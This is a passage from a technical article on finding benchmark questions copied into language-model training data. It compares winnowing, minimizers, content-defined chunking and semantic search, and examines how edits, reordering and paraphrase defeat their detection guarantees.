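1. A passage of w + n − 1 units contains exactly w n-grams.
2. Their hashes form one complete run, which is the same in both texts.
3. The rule looks only at the hashes in the run, so it keeps the same one in both texts.

A passage one unit shorter has only w − 1 hashes, so every run of w hashes that overlaps it also includes a hash from the surrounding text. If the hashes immediately before and after the passage are smaller than all of its own, winnowing keeps none of the passage's hashes.

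In the example, t is 8 characters. The farmer question has thirteen words, so a program using 8-grams can set w as high as 6 and still be guaranteed to find an exact copy.

A grid with stride w in one text gives the same threshold, but the program must then check every position in the other text. Winnowing reduces the number of hashes to compare in both texts. The two texts can use different values of w, and the larger one then sets the threshold, because the smallest hash in a long run is also the smallest in any shorter run within it that contains that hash. A developer could therefore keep every benchmark hash and winnow only the corpus.

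### How many hashes a guarantee costs

On random hashes, winnowing keeps a share of

$$\frac{2}{w+1}$$

which is called its density. To see why, take two neighbouring runs, which together cover w + 1 hashes. The smallest of these is equally likely to be in any position. If it is somewhere in the middle, both runs contain it and the second run adds nothing new. If it is the first hash, the second run doesn't contain it and has to keep a different one. If it is the last, the second run is the first to contain it. So the second run adds a fingerprint in two cases out of w + 1.

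Schleimer and colleagues also proved that no "local" method, meaning one that picks a hash from each run by looking only at that run, can have a density below 1.5/(w + 1). Their proof uses two runs with exactly one hash between them. Because the runs don't overlap, the two picks are independent. More than half the time, the second pick comes at the same place in its run as the first, or later. At least w hashes then lie between the two picks. Those hashes include a complete run with neither pick in it, so the method must keep a third hash. This makes an average of at least 1.5 kept hashes for every w + 1 hashes.

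Winnowing is therefore at most a third above the minimum. Schleimer and colleagues conjectured that it was already optimal and that no local method could go below 2/(w + 1).

Most of the later work comes from biology, where researchers use the same rule to compare DNA sequences. They call the kept n-grams minimizers and, according to *Minmers are a generalization of minimizers that enable unbiased local Jaccard estimation*, introduced them independently of winnowing. Kille, Groot Koerkamp and colleagues (2024), in *A near-tight lower bound on the density of forward sampling schemes*, proved a better bound for "forward" methods, whose pick never moves backwards as the run slides along the text. Winnowing is one of these. Their density is at least

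$$\frac{1}{w+n}\left\lceil \frac{w+n}{w} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The idea is to write w + n random characters around a circle. Kept positions can be at most w apart, so there must be at least (w + n)/w of them, rounded up.

With n = 1, the bound is 2/(w + 1). The 2003 conjecture treated hashes as independent random values, which amounts to treating each hash as a single character, so the new bound proves the conjecture for forward methods. Researchers don't yet know how much a method could gain by moving backwards, but in the small cases that Kille and colleagues solved, the largest improvement was from 0.375 to 0.371.

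Real n-grams overlap, though, and a method that uses the text inside them can keep a smaller fraction than 2/(w + 1). Minimap2, a program that matches DNA sequences, uses w = 19 and n = 19. At these settings, winnowing with random hashes keeps 10.0% of n-grams, the best known method keeps 7.9%, and the lower bound is 7.7%.

*The mod-minimizer* (Groot Koerkamp and Pibiri, 2024) describes one such method, designed for long n-grams. It finds the smallest very short string in the run's text, divides that string's position by w, and uses the remainder to choose which n-gram to keep. With 256 possible characters, its density is within 1% of the lower bound when n is one more than a multiple of w. For 50-character n-grams and w = 7, it keeps about 16% of the hashes, while winnowing keeps 25%. The possible improvement over winnowing is smaller when w is large. With 50-character n-grams and w = 100,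 winnowing keeps 2%, and no forward method can keep fewer than about 1.5%.

A program can also keep positions instead of n-grams. *The Anti-Lexicographic SUS-Anchor* (Groot Koerkamp, 2026) describes a method that looks at each stretch of w characters and picks the start of the "smallest" piece of text that occurs only once in it. It uses an unusual alphabetical order that makes picks less likely to overlap. On random text with 4 or 32 possible characters, the density was within 1% of the minimum, 2/(w + 1). Here w is the whole guarantee threshold, so at a threshold of 149 characters the method keeps about 1.3% of positions, compared with 2% for winnowing with 50-character n-grams. However, a picked position may be so close to the end of the shared passage that too little shared text follows it to hash, so the program has to compare the text on both sides of the position. The advantage may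 also shrink on real data. On a human chromosome with w = 63, the method kept slightly more positions than ordinary random minimizers.

The 2/(w + 1) formula fails when n-grams are very short. Winnowing keeps every occurrence of the n-gram with the smallest hash, so with σ possible characters its density can't fall below 1/σⁿ, as *On Minimizers of Minimum Density* (2025) notes. DNA has four letters, so for n = 3 the limit is 1/64, however large w is. With 50-character n-grams, the limit is too small to matter.

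### Winnowing on web pages

Schleimer and colleagues tested both rules on 500,000 web pages, using 50-character n-grams. They set w = 100 for winnowing, which gives a threshold of 149 characters, and p = 50 for the other rule. Each rule kept between 38 and 39 million of the 1.94 billion hashes, very close to the predictions.

But 0 mod 50 left one stretch of 29,983 characters without a single fingerprint, nearly eight times as long as the text of the average page. On random data, the chance that a given stretch of about that length has no fingerprint is less than 1 in 10²⁶⁰. The web has long repetitive passages, such as sensor readings that are almost all zeros. These passages have few distinct n-grams, and if none of the n-grams' hashes is a multiple of 50, the program keeps no fingerprints from them.

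Winnowing has the opposite problem with repetitive text, where it keeps too many hashes. In a long row of zeros all the hashes are equal, so every run is a tie. Winnowing breaks ties by choosing the rightmost hash, which is a new one each time, so it keeps nearly all of them. A variant called robust winnowing chooses the same hash as the previous run if possible, and so keeps only one hash in w in a row of zeros. The guarantee still holds because both copies keep the same hash value, though perhaps from slightly different places. On the web pages, robust winnowing reduced the density only from 1.986% to 1.983%.

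MOSS, a service that has checked programming assignments for plagiarism since 1997, uses robust winnowing. Schleimer and colleagues report that every missed copy they learned of came from a software bug or a user's mistake. This record is weaker evidence than the proof, since users can't report copies they didn't notice.

Winnowing also works with words. Citron and Ginsparg (2014), in *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus*, compared 757,000 scientific papers using 7-word n-grams. Winnowing reduced the number of hashes by a factor of 3.6, and the only drawback was a small loss of sensitivity to shared passages of fewer than 12 words. This fits w = 6, which in theory gives a factor of 3.5 and a threshold of 12 words. The index fitted into about 12 gigabytes of memory. With these settings, an exact copy of the farmer question would always share a fingerprint with the original.

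### Chonkers, a chunking method with a guarantee

A chunking method can guarantee a match only if it limits both how long a chunk can be and how far the surrounding text can affect the cuts inside a passage. Hash-based chunking without size limits meets only the second condition, and adding size limits meets the first but breaks the second. Berger designed Chonkers to meet both.

Chonkers doesn't look for places to cut. It starts with tiny pieces, such as single characters, and merges neighbours in layers. Each layer has a size limit, normally twice that of the layer before, and three phases:

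1. A chunk that is smaller than both its neighbours merges with the one on its right. If the result would be too large, it tries the one on its left.
2. Identical chunks in a row merge into one.
3. The program looks at neighbouring chunks that would still fit within the limit if merged. It gives each boundary between them a priority from 0 to 5, based on where the bits of the two chunks first differ, and merges them in order of priority.

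Let U be the size limit in the last layer. Except in repetitive text, every chunk is smaller than U. In any pair of neighbouring chunks, one or both have size U/2 or more, and the average chunk size is at least 3U/8.

Each merge depends only on nearby chunks, so an edit can affect only nearby cuts. Within the last layer, its effects reach at most 9U to the right and 12U to the left. Each earlier layer has half the size limit of the next and adds at most half as much, so the total is at most twice the last layer's reach, or 18U to the right and 24U to the left.

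Berger points out that bounds like these make it possible to find every shared passage above a chosen length, but doesn't calculate that length. It follows from the figures above:

1. Text before a copied passage can affect cuts only in the first 18U of the passage.
2. Text after it can affect cuts only in the last 24U.
3. In between, both copies have the same cuts. Chunks are shorter than U, so any stretch of 2U contains at least two cuts and therefore a whole chunk.

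A copy of 44U is therefore certain to share a chunk with the original. (Berger's bound is for a single edit, but we can turn one copy's surroundings into the other's one edit at a time, and none of these edits reaches further into the passage.)

Repetitive text is an exception because a row of identical chunks becomes one chunk, which can be any length. A row of 300 underscores on one page and a row of 500 on another might each become a single chunk, and the two chunks would have different hashes. Berger's solution is to compare the repeated piece instead of the whole chunk.

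In Berger's tests, the average chunk was about 0.7U. If chunks average 64 characters, U is about 91 characters and the threshold is about 4,000. The next table compares this with other methods that also store about one hash per 64 characters. All but Chonkers and hash-based chunking use 50-character n-grams, and the figures are calculations that assume random hashes:

| Method | Guarantee threshold in characters |
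|---|---|
| Grid in one text, every position in the other | 113 |
| Best that any forward method could achieve | 145 |
| Winnowing | 176 |
| 0 mod p with the repair | about 505 |
| Chonkers | about 4,000 |
| 0 mod p, or hash-based chunking | none |

Chonkers would guarantee a match for a 300-character question only if U were less than 7 characters. Its chunks would then average under 5 characters, so a match would not be evidence of copying.

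Edits usually affect far less text than the bounds allow. Berger deleted single characters from random strings, Linux source code and German fiction, and measured how far away the cuts changed. The average distance was always below 0.7U. The largest was about 4.4U to the left and 3.2U to the right. If surrounding text never affected cuts farther away than that, the threshold would be a little under 10U, or roughly 880 characters for 64-character chunks. This threshold is unproven, and it is still five times the threshold for winnowing.

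The strict bounds don't make Chonkers better at saving storage, either. Berger tested it on ten versions of the Linux source code, with U set to 12 kilobytes so that chunks averaged 8,475 bytes. Its chunk sizes varied much less than those of most other methods, with a standard deviation of 2,227 bytes compared with 5,374 for FastCDC. But Chonkers reduced the data by a factor of 4.71 and FastCDC by 4.95, even though FastCDC's chunks were larger on average, which normally makes it harder to find duplicates. Only three of the nine other methods reduced the data less than Chonkers did. Berger also expects Chonkers to be slower than existing methods.

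### The rules on real copied text

A guarantee doesn't always improve results in practice. Jēkabsons (2020), in *Evaluation of Fingerprint Selection Algorithms for Local Text Reuse Detection*, compared six rules on real cases of text reuse in computer science theses. In about half the cases, the reused text made up less than 1% of the document, and about two thirds involved paraphrasing. The six rules were:

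- keeping every p-th hash
- 0 mod p
- winnowing
- Hailstorm, which keeps an n-gram if its smallest word hash belongs to its first or last word
- frequency-biased winnowing, which also considers how common an n-gram is
- Jēkabsons's own modification of frequency-biased winnowing

Winnowing, 0 mod p and the modified rule did best. In a follow-up with five of the rules, *Evaluation of Fingerprint Selection Algorithms for Two-Stage Plagiarism Detection* (2021), 0 mod p and winnowing were again among the best.

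Hailstorm guarantees that it keeps at least one n-gram from any passage of 2n − 2 words, but it was not among the best rules. If the word with the smallest hash is in the first half of the passage, the n-gram that starts with it fits inside the passage. If it is in the second half, the n-gram that ends with it fits. Hailstorm keeps that n-gram in either case. On random hashes its density is 2/n, so it has the same threshold and density as winnowing with w = n − 1.

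The good results for 0 mod p are less surprising because the test covered the first stage of plagiarism detection, in which a program looks for documents that might be sources. As in the test on blog posts and Swiss web pages, a program can miss some copied passages and still find the source. Paraphrasing also breaks up the unchanged passages that winnowing's guarantee depends on.

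## Do the guarantees survive insertions, deletions and reordering?

An n-gram filter is still certain to find an edited copy if the edits are few enough for the length of the question. A 50-word question keeps at least one 13-gram after any two word replacements, and at least one 8-gram after any five. It also keeps a 13-gram after one block of it is moved elsewhere. Ordinary content-defined chunking doesn't guarantee a match even for an exact copy, and three changed characters can cut its chance of a meaningful match with a 300-character question from 83% to about 2%.

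### The longest untouched run

Suppose someone replaces e words in a question of T words. The other T − e words form at most e + 1 unbroken runs, because each replacement splits the text in one place. The runs can't all be shorter than their average length, so the longest has at least

$$\left\lceil \frac{T-e}{e+1} \right\rceil$$

words, rounded up. If that number is at least as large as a method's guarantee threshold, the method is certain to find the copy. With four replacements in a 50-word question, for example, 46 words remain in five runs, so one run has at least ten words.

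Deleting a word does the same damage as replacing it. Inserting a word does slightly less, because it splits a run without removing anything. After e insertions, the longest run has at least T/(e + 1) words, rounded up. An inserted sentence counts as one insertion, since it also splits the text in only one place.

The table shows how many changes a 50-word question can take before a match is no longer certain:

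| Method | Guarantee threshold in words | Replaced or deleted words | Insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-grams | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 13-grams | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| Winnowing with 4-grams and w = 6 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 8-grams | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Hash-based chunking | none | no guarantee, even for an exact copy | no guarantee, even for an exact copy |

The same argument works for characters. If the program compares 50-character windows at every position in both texts, a 300-character question is certain to match with up to five changed characters. With the 99-character threshold of Data Portraits, a match is certain only with up to two.

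These are worst cases, in which the edits are spread evenly through the question. If five replacements fall at random in a 50-word question, at least one 13-gram survives 94% of the time and at least one 20-gram 40% of the time. Winnowing with a threshold of 9 hardly ever fails, because only 56 of the 2.1 million ways to place five replacements leave every unchanged run shorter than nine words.

Real edits also tend to cluster, which leaves longer untouched runs. Motamen, Lou and Farnoud (2026), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Data Deduplication Under a Constant Edit Model*, cite a study of two versions of the source code of Bash, a command-line program. The study rejected the hypothesis that edits were spread uniformly for over 97% of the files. People may edit exam questions differently from code, but several changes within one phrase would still do little more damage than a single change.

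### When one surviving n-gram isn't enough

The table assumes that a single match is enough to flag a copy. Many filters require more overlap, so they tolerate fewer edits.

A 100-word question has 88 13-grams, and each replaced word can spoil up to 13 of them, so at least one survives any six replacements. But Beam's filter required 30% of an item's distinct 13-grams to match. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam's developers chose this rule after testing how many copies different settings caught and how many false matches they produced. Four replacements leave at least 36 of the 88 13-grams (41%), but five can leave only 23 (26%), so the rule is certain to catch a copy only if it has at most four replacements.

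The gap is wider for the filter in *K2-Horizon*, which removes a document at a score of 0.85. A 50-word question has 43 8-grams. Suppose they all count equally and the document also contains the full answer, which is worth a quarter of the score. One replacement in the middle of the question then lowers the score to about 0.86, and two can lower it to 0.72. At least one 8-gram would still match after five replacements, but the filter might keep the document after two.

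Xu and colleagues used an even stricter rule in their search for copied benchmark questions. They called a question "dirty" if at least 80% of its 50-character windows occurred somewhere in the corpus, and "suspicious" if between 20% and 80% did. A question of 50 five-letter words has 42 such windows at a stride of one word. Replacing one word in the middle changes nine of them, so only 79% still match and the question no longer counts as dirty. They found 27.7% of MMLU questions in DCLM-baseline, but this figure could leave out many copies with a single changed word.

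### Lightly edited questions in a web corpus

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) measured how many copies exact matching misses because of light edits. Its search engine represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for related words. It builds variations of a phrase one word at a time and drops any that don't occur in the corpus. It also allows inserted and deleted words, with a smaller penalty for common ones such as "the".

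Researchers took up to 400 questions from each of seven benchmarks and searched for them in FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. They counted a question as contaminated if at least 80% of its 10-token windows had a match. Exact matching flagged 338 of the 2,564 questions. Soft matching flagged 36 more, and after reading them, the researchers judged 29 to be genuine. Of these, 18 had small changes to the text, such as an added comma, and 11 were the same problem with different details, usually numbers.

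One of the 18 was an MMLU question that begins "The difference between dc and ac in electric circuits". The corpus contained it with one "in" missing. The question has 15 words and uses "in" twice. Deleting either one leaves no 13-gram intact, but at least one 8-gram survives.

Soft matching found about 9% more contaminated questions, so light edits were a fairly small problem in this corpus. Removing punctuation before hashing would have caught some of them anyway. But the search would have missed heavier edits, because 80% of a question's windows still had to match. It also compares single words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States".

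### How many chunks survive

An edit can destroy a chunk by changing its text or by moving the cut at its start. Cuts can move only within the w characters after an edit, where w is the window length, as *sec-cs* (2016), a paper on cloud storage, also notes. A chunk therefore survives if there are no edits in its text or in the w characters before it.

Suppose that edits occur at random, at an average rate of r per character. A chunk of L characters then survives with probability of about

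$$e^{-r(L+w)}$$

With random hashing and no size limits, chunk lengths are roughly exponentially distributed with mean c. Averaging over them, the share of chunks that survive is

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{c}\,e^{-L/c}\,e^{-r(L+w)}\,dL = \frac{e^{-rw}}{1+rc}$$

With one edit per 100 characters, 16-character windows and 64-character chunks, this gives

$$\frac{e^{-0.16}}{1+0.64} \approx 0.52$$

so about half the chunks survive. With LBFS's 48-byte windows and 8-kilobyte chunks, fewer than 1% do. By comparison, about 61% of 50-character n-grams survive at the same edit rate.

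This estimate applies to texts that are much longer than a chunk. A short question has few whole chunks, and each edit shortens the unchanged runs that could contain one. Three evenly spaced changes to a 300-character question leave four unchanged runs of about 74 characters. With 64-character chunks, the chance that at least one of these runs contains a whole chunk of at least 50 characters is about 2%, compared with 83% for the unedited question. An n-gram filter with 50-character windows at every position still finds 101 of the question's 251 windows.

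Storage researchers have studied the best chunk size for edited data. Lou and Farnoud (2021), in *Data Deduplication with Random Substitutions*, modelled a file made of B blocks, each an imperfect copy of one of a smaller set of originals, in which every bit has a fixed chance of changing. As B grows, chunking can reduce the file only by a limited factor if the average chunk is much longer or much shorter than log B. Motamen and colleagues instead kept the number of edits per block constant, regardless of block length. With a suitable chunk size, the reduction can then grow without limit, whether the edits replace single bits or insert whole strings. Both results describe total savings over many copies, so they don't guarantee a match for any particular copy.

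In *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how real edits change chunks. Some search systems store a vector for each chunk and must recompute it when the chunk changes. The researchers took successive versions of 120 Wikipedia articles in Chinese and English, cut them into chunks of around 300 tokens, and calculated how much of each new version was in chunks that the old version didn't have.

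In the 28 English articles where no more than 5% of the text had changed, the results were:

| Where the program cuts | Share of the new version in changed chunks |
|---|---|
| At fixed positions | 46% |
| At content-defined points | 27% |
| Mostly at paragraph breaks | 25% |

Which of the last two methods did better depended on the chunk sizes. In a separate test on five articles, the researchers inserted new text equal to 1% of each article at its start. This changed every chunk under fixed-position chunking, but less than 30% of the text under either of the other methods.

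In a subset of the English articles, about a third of the text in changed content-defined chunks came from chunks whose entire wording was already in the old version. These chunks counted as changed because the program had cut the old version in different places. Bian and colleagues note that the program's size limits can cause this.

The content-defined program also failed on four Chinese articles. It hashes units separated by spaces, and Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so some units were longer than the program's maximum chunk size.

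### Moved text

A block of text keeps all the n-grams inside it when it moves. The only n-grams lost are those that spanned its old edges or the point where it was inserted. If someone rearranges the paragraphs of a long reading passage, an n-gram filter will still find nearly all of it.

We can extend the counting argument to moves. Moving one block breaks the text in at most three places: at each end of the block and at the point where it lands. No words disappear, so the T words remain in at most four pieces, and m moves leave at most 3m + 1. The longest piece has at least

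$$\left\lceil \frac{T}{3m+1} \right\rceil$$

words. For a 50-word question, that means 13 words after one move and eight after two. A filter with 13-grams is therefore certain to find the question after any single move, and one with 8-grams after any two. With 20-grams, one move can be enough to hide it.

Short questions are more vulnerable. Someone could reword the farmer question as "How many sheep are left if a farmer has 17 sheep and sells 9?" This swaps the two sentences and adds "if". The longer original sentence has eight words, so one of the question's six 8-grams survives, but its only 13-gram does not.

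Answer options are often shorter still. Suppose a program indexes the question "Which of these is a noble gas?" together with its four options: helium, oxygen, nitrogen and chlorine. The text has 11 words and four 8-grams, each of which includes the end of the question and the first option. If a website shuffles the options, an 8-gram survives only if helium still comes first. That happens in six of the 24 possible orders, and the other 18 leave no match. Indexing the question without its options doesn't help here, because its seven words are too few to form an 8-gram.

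A smaller n would help with reordering, since no program that compares n-grams can recognise a moved piece shorter than n. Schleimer and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest n that still eliminates coincidental matches.

For content-defined chunking, a moved block is like any other copied passage and normally matches only if it contains a whole chunk.

### Edit distance with moves

Another approach is to measure the distance between two texts. The usual edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. Reordered texts are far apart by this measure. Moving a 100-character sentence to the other end of a paragraph can take 200 edits, 100 to delete it and 100 to insert it again.

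Cormode and Muthukrishnan (2007), in *The string edit distance matching problem with moves*, also count moving a block of any length as one operation, so moving the sentence adds only one to the distance. Finding the exact distance with moves is NP-complete, meaning no known efficient method works for every pair of texts, so they estimate it.

Their method, edit-sensitive parsing, resembles content-defined chunking in several layers:

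1. The program divides the text into blocks of two or three characters, using nearby content to decide where each block ends.
2. It gives each block a name, with the same name for identical blocks.
3. It treats the names as a new, shorter text and repeats the process until only one block is left.
4. It counts how often each name occurs in all the layers and compares these counts between the two texts.

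An edit or a move changes only a few blocks in each layer, so texts that differ by only a few edits or moves have similar counts.

The theorem guarantees an estimate within a factor of O(log n log* n) of the true distance, where n is the length of the searched text and the O allows for a constant multiplier. Log* n is the number of times you have to take the logarithm of n to reach 1 or less, which is only 5 when n is a trillion. The algorithm takes nearly linear time, while a straightforward search would compare every character of the question with every character of the text.

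This factor is too large to guarantee that the program can recognise a short question. For a corpus of a trillion characters, log n is about 40 in base 2, so the factor is about 200 even if the constant is 1. Two edits to a 300-character question could then produce an estimate of 400. Any 300-character text can be turned into any other with at most 300 replacements, so the estimate might not distinguish the copy from an unrelated passage. Searching one 5,000-character page at a time reduces the factor to about 50, again taking the constant as 1. Actual estimates may be much more accurate than the theorem guarantees.

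### MinJoin

Zhang and Zhang (2018), in *MinJoin*, use a form of content-defined chunking to find all pairs of strings within K ordinary edits of each other. Their program works as follows:

1. It hashes the short run of q characters that starts at each position.
2. It cuts the string wherever a hash is strictly smaller than all the others within r positions on either side.
3. It looks for pairs of strings that have a piece in common.
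4. It calculates the exact edit distance of each pair and keeps those within K edits, so it never reports a false match.

The program chooses r for each string so that it makes about T cuts, where T is a number of cuts, not words. Zhang and Zhang then use the untouched-run argument that two strings of about N characters within K edits of each other share a run of at least (N − K)/(K + 1) characters. If that run contains enough cuts, at least two neighbouring cuts should appear in both strings, so the strings should share the piece between those cuts.

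The paper's main lemma shows that the two strings share a piece with a probability of at least 98% when T is 120K. To cover every pair in a collection of n strings, the program repeats the process about log n times with new hash functions and pools the pieces. The theorem guarantees that all pairs within K edits then share a piece, except with a probability that shrinks polynomially as n grows.

This guarantee is weaker than winnowing's, which always holds for an unchanged run above the threshold. For example, a row of identical characters, however long, has no strictly smallest hash, so MinJoin never cuts inside it. The analysis assumes that nearby runs of q characters are all different and that the strings are much longer than K × q. The proof also assumes that the shared run has at least 115 cuts on average. With T = 120K, this requires K to be about 29 or more, and for K = 1 the average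 is only about 60.

The lemma's setting would be useless for a single exam question because even K = 1 requires 120 cuts, or one every 2.5 characters in a 300-character question. Zhang and Zhang call this value "overly pessimistic" and found that T between K/5 and K worked well. With such settings and no repetition, MinJoin found every similar pair in all their test datasets, which consisted of protein sequences, medical abstracts and stretches of DNA. Average string lengths in these datasets ranged from 445 to 20,000 characters.

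MinJoin also compares whole strings, so it is not designed to find a question inside a web page. The page is far more than K edits away from the question. The program would also cut the page much more coarsely than the question, because r depends on string length. Using the same r for every string would fix this, but Zhang and Zhang avoided it because long strings would then have many pieces and produce many false candidates.

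### FindMyText

*FindMyText* (Olsen, Lison and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses winnowing to find edited passages in large corpora, mainly to check whether a corpus contains copyrighted text. The tool winnows 4-word n-grams with w = 6, so any unchanged run of nine words is certain to share a fingerprint with the original.

One shared 4-gram is weak evidence of copying, so the tool also compares fingerprint positions. In a copied passage, the fingerprints come in the same order and are shifted by about the same distance. The tool links two shared fingerprints into a chain if they are at most 30 characters apart in the text being checked and their shifts differ by at most 10 characters. A chain can continue across a small insertion but not across an added sentence. The tool ignores chains of fewer than five fingerprints and scores each document by its longest chain.

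This makes the tool much less sensitive to short copies. The 13-word farmer question has ten 4-grams, and winnowing would normally keep two or three of them, so the tool would usually ignore even an exact copy. An unchanged run must be at least 33 words long to guarantee five fingerprints, and these must also be close enough together to form a chain.

The researchers tested the tool on three corpora, with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative examples for each. They used an alignment algorithm, which finds the best-matching parts of two texts and tolerates small differences, to decide what counted as a copy:

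- For a **positive example**, they took a passage from the corpus and made the kinds of changes that web processing causes, such as different capitals, hyphens and quotation marks. They then added unrelated text. The shared passage was about half a page long.
- For a **negative example**, they took a whole document from the corpus, shuffled its parts, paraphrased some of them with a language model and inserted menus or page headers. They continued until the two texts shared no passage longer than one or two sentences.

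The results are given as AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Corpus | Documents | AUC for the number of shared fingerprints | AUC for the longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 381,000 | 0.868 | 0.998 |
| arXiv papers | 245,000 | 0.335 | 0.991 |
| HPLT web pages | 50.7 million | 0.907 | 0.999 |

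The researchers also halved the alignment score required for a positive example, which made the shared passages shorter. Chains still had an AUC of at least 0.982 on every corpus, while the AUC for simple counts fell to between 0.122 and 0.843. Even these shorter passages were much longer than most exam questions.

For decontamination, this test's negative examples should be labelled as positives, because a shuffled or paraphrased test question is still a leaked question. On the arXiv papers, the simple count gave the shuffled and paraphrased version a higher score than the real copy about two times in three, probably because a long paper keeps many of its 4-grams when its parts move. That is a failure when searching for copyrighted passages, but it could help a developer find rearranged test questions.

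## Do the guarantees survive paraphrase and translation, and do missed copies raise scores?

None of the guarantees survives paraphrase or translation, because each depends on an unbroken stretch of shared text, which a reworded or translated copy may not contain. Copies that filters miss can raise scores. In experiments with fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset), reworded copies added about 10 points on one benchmark, even on questions with no copy in the training data. The effect in pretraining is less certain, because models lose much of what they learn early on.

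### One question, rewritten

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, used a strong language model such as GPT-4 to reword test questions. If a filter still found a match, the model had to try again. These are parts of the GSM8K question about duck eggs:

| Original | Rewritten | Longest shared run |
|---|---|---|
| Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day | Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day | 2 words |
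| bakes muffins for her friends every day with four | uses four to bake muffins for her friends daily | 4 words |
| How much in dollars does she make every day | What is the daily amount in dollars that she earns | 2 words |

Of the full question's 52 words, 30 survive in the same order, but no unbroken run is longer than four words. Filters that use 8-grams or 5-grams therefore find nothing. A 4-gram filter would find "muffins for her friends" and "at the farmers' market", but the second phrase would also match unrelated pages about farmers' markets.

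The formula for edited copies is consistent with this result, since it guarantees an unbroken run of only two words when 22 of the 52 words are replaced. Winnowing and one-sided grids also fail because they need a shared n-gram. Content-defined chunking would need a whole chunk to fall within the 20-character string "muffinsforherfriends".

These rewrites were designed to be hard to detect, but ordinary rewording can be just as hard to catch. Yang and colleagues found "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" in the MATH test set and "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" in its training set. The longest run of words the two questions share is "how many".

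### Searching Olmo 3's training data by meaning

Spiesberger and colleagues looked for semantic duplicates in all of Olmo 3's post-training datasets and a 1% sample of its pretraining text, about 260 gigabytes in total. They counted a training text as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. This includes harder problems that contain the test problem as a special case.

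The search had four steps:

1. An embedding model turned every test item and every piece of training text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings got similar vectors.
2. For each test item, the program ranked the training texts by cosine similarity:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Here u and v are the two vectors, and a value of 1 means that they point the same way.

3. From the top 0.1% in each of five datasets, the program took 100 candidates, either the closest ones or a random sample. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, judged whether each was a duplicate.
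4. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, checked the pairs that the first judge had flagged.

All of the MBPP problems and 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, had at least one semantic duplicate among their closest candidates. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. The single closest text was a duplicate for only 28.4% of CodeForces problems, so a search that checked only that text would have missed most of the problems with duplicates.

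The results differed for two other benchmarks. The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries that a program generated from logic trees. For ZebraLogic they found few beyond the word-for-word copies.

Some of the MBPP duplicates share almost no text with the test item. One test problem is to write a Python function that computes the volume of a sphere, and the training data has a one-line function in another programming language that does this. Another is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any part of a binary string. Its duplicate is to find the largest sum of any contiguous part of a list, which the same algorithm solves.

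The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to test the first judge. The judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same problem. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs when the training problem was the more general one. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates in any category.

The judge accepted 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs. This error rate matters because a problem counts as contaminated if even one of its candidates is judged a duplicate. If those errors were independent, the judge would accept at least one of 100 unrelated candidates 99% of the time. The MBPP result is still credible, because about 40% of the sampled candidates were duplicates, far more than errors could explain, and the second judge removed some false positives. The CodeForces result is less vulnerable to such errors, since the judge accepted none of the unrelated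 pairs there.

### What the filters catch

Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published decontamination methods, nearly all of which match strings, on the duplicates they had confirmed:

| Method | CodeForces pairs caught | MBPP pairs caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character strings | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's 13-grams | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
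| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Two methods designed for computer code did no better, each catching about 0.2% of the MBPP pairs.

These rates don't show what share of all copies a filter catches. The Olmo team filtered the data before the search began, so the copies that are easiest to find may already have been gone.

A language model also sorted 1,150 CodeForces pairs and 1,200 MBPP pairs by the form of duplication:

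| Form | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Different programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Different human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Complementary problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

The first row gives a rough upper limit on what better string matching, including content-defined chunking, could find. If it caught every near-verbatim pair, it would find about 15% of the CodeForces duplicates and 2% of the MBPP ones, about 4 and 2 percentage points more than the existing methods found combined. The limit is rough because some paraphrases also contain a long shared run.

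### Training on reworded test items

Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 how much reworded questions could raise a score. They trained two Llama 2 models on rewritten test sets, going through the MMLU set 16 times, and then tested them on the originals:

| Model | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | 45.3 | 88.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | MMLU | 54.8 | 89.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | 14.6 | 86.7 |
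| Llama 2 13B | GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 |

(In the MMLU runs shown, the answer options kept their wording. When the researchers reworded those too, the scores were 82.0 and 85.9.)

This was far more exposure than a model would get from the web, and every test question had a reworded copy in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore split each benchmark in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, the seen items, and tested it on the original questions from both halves and on a related control benchmark. If scores rise on the unseen items but not on the control, the model has learned something specific to the benchmark, which they call shallow generalisation.

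The table gives accuracy in per cent. For MuSR, it uses the most heavily altered duplicates, and for ZebraLogic the paraphrased ones.

| Benchmark | Before | Exact duplicates, seen / unseen | Semantic duplicates, seen / unseen | Control, before / after semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
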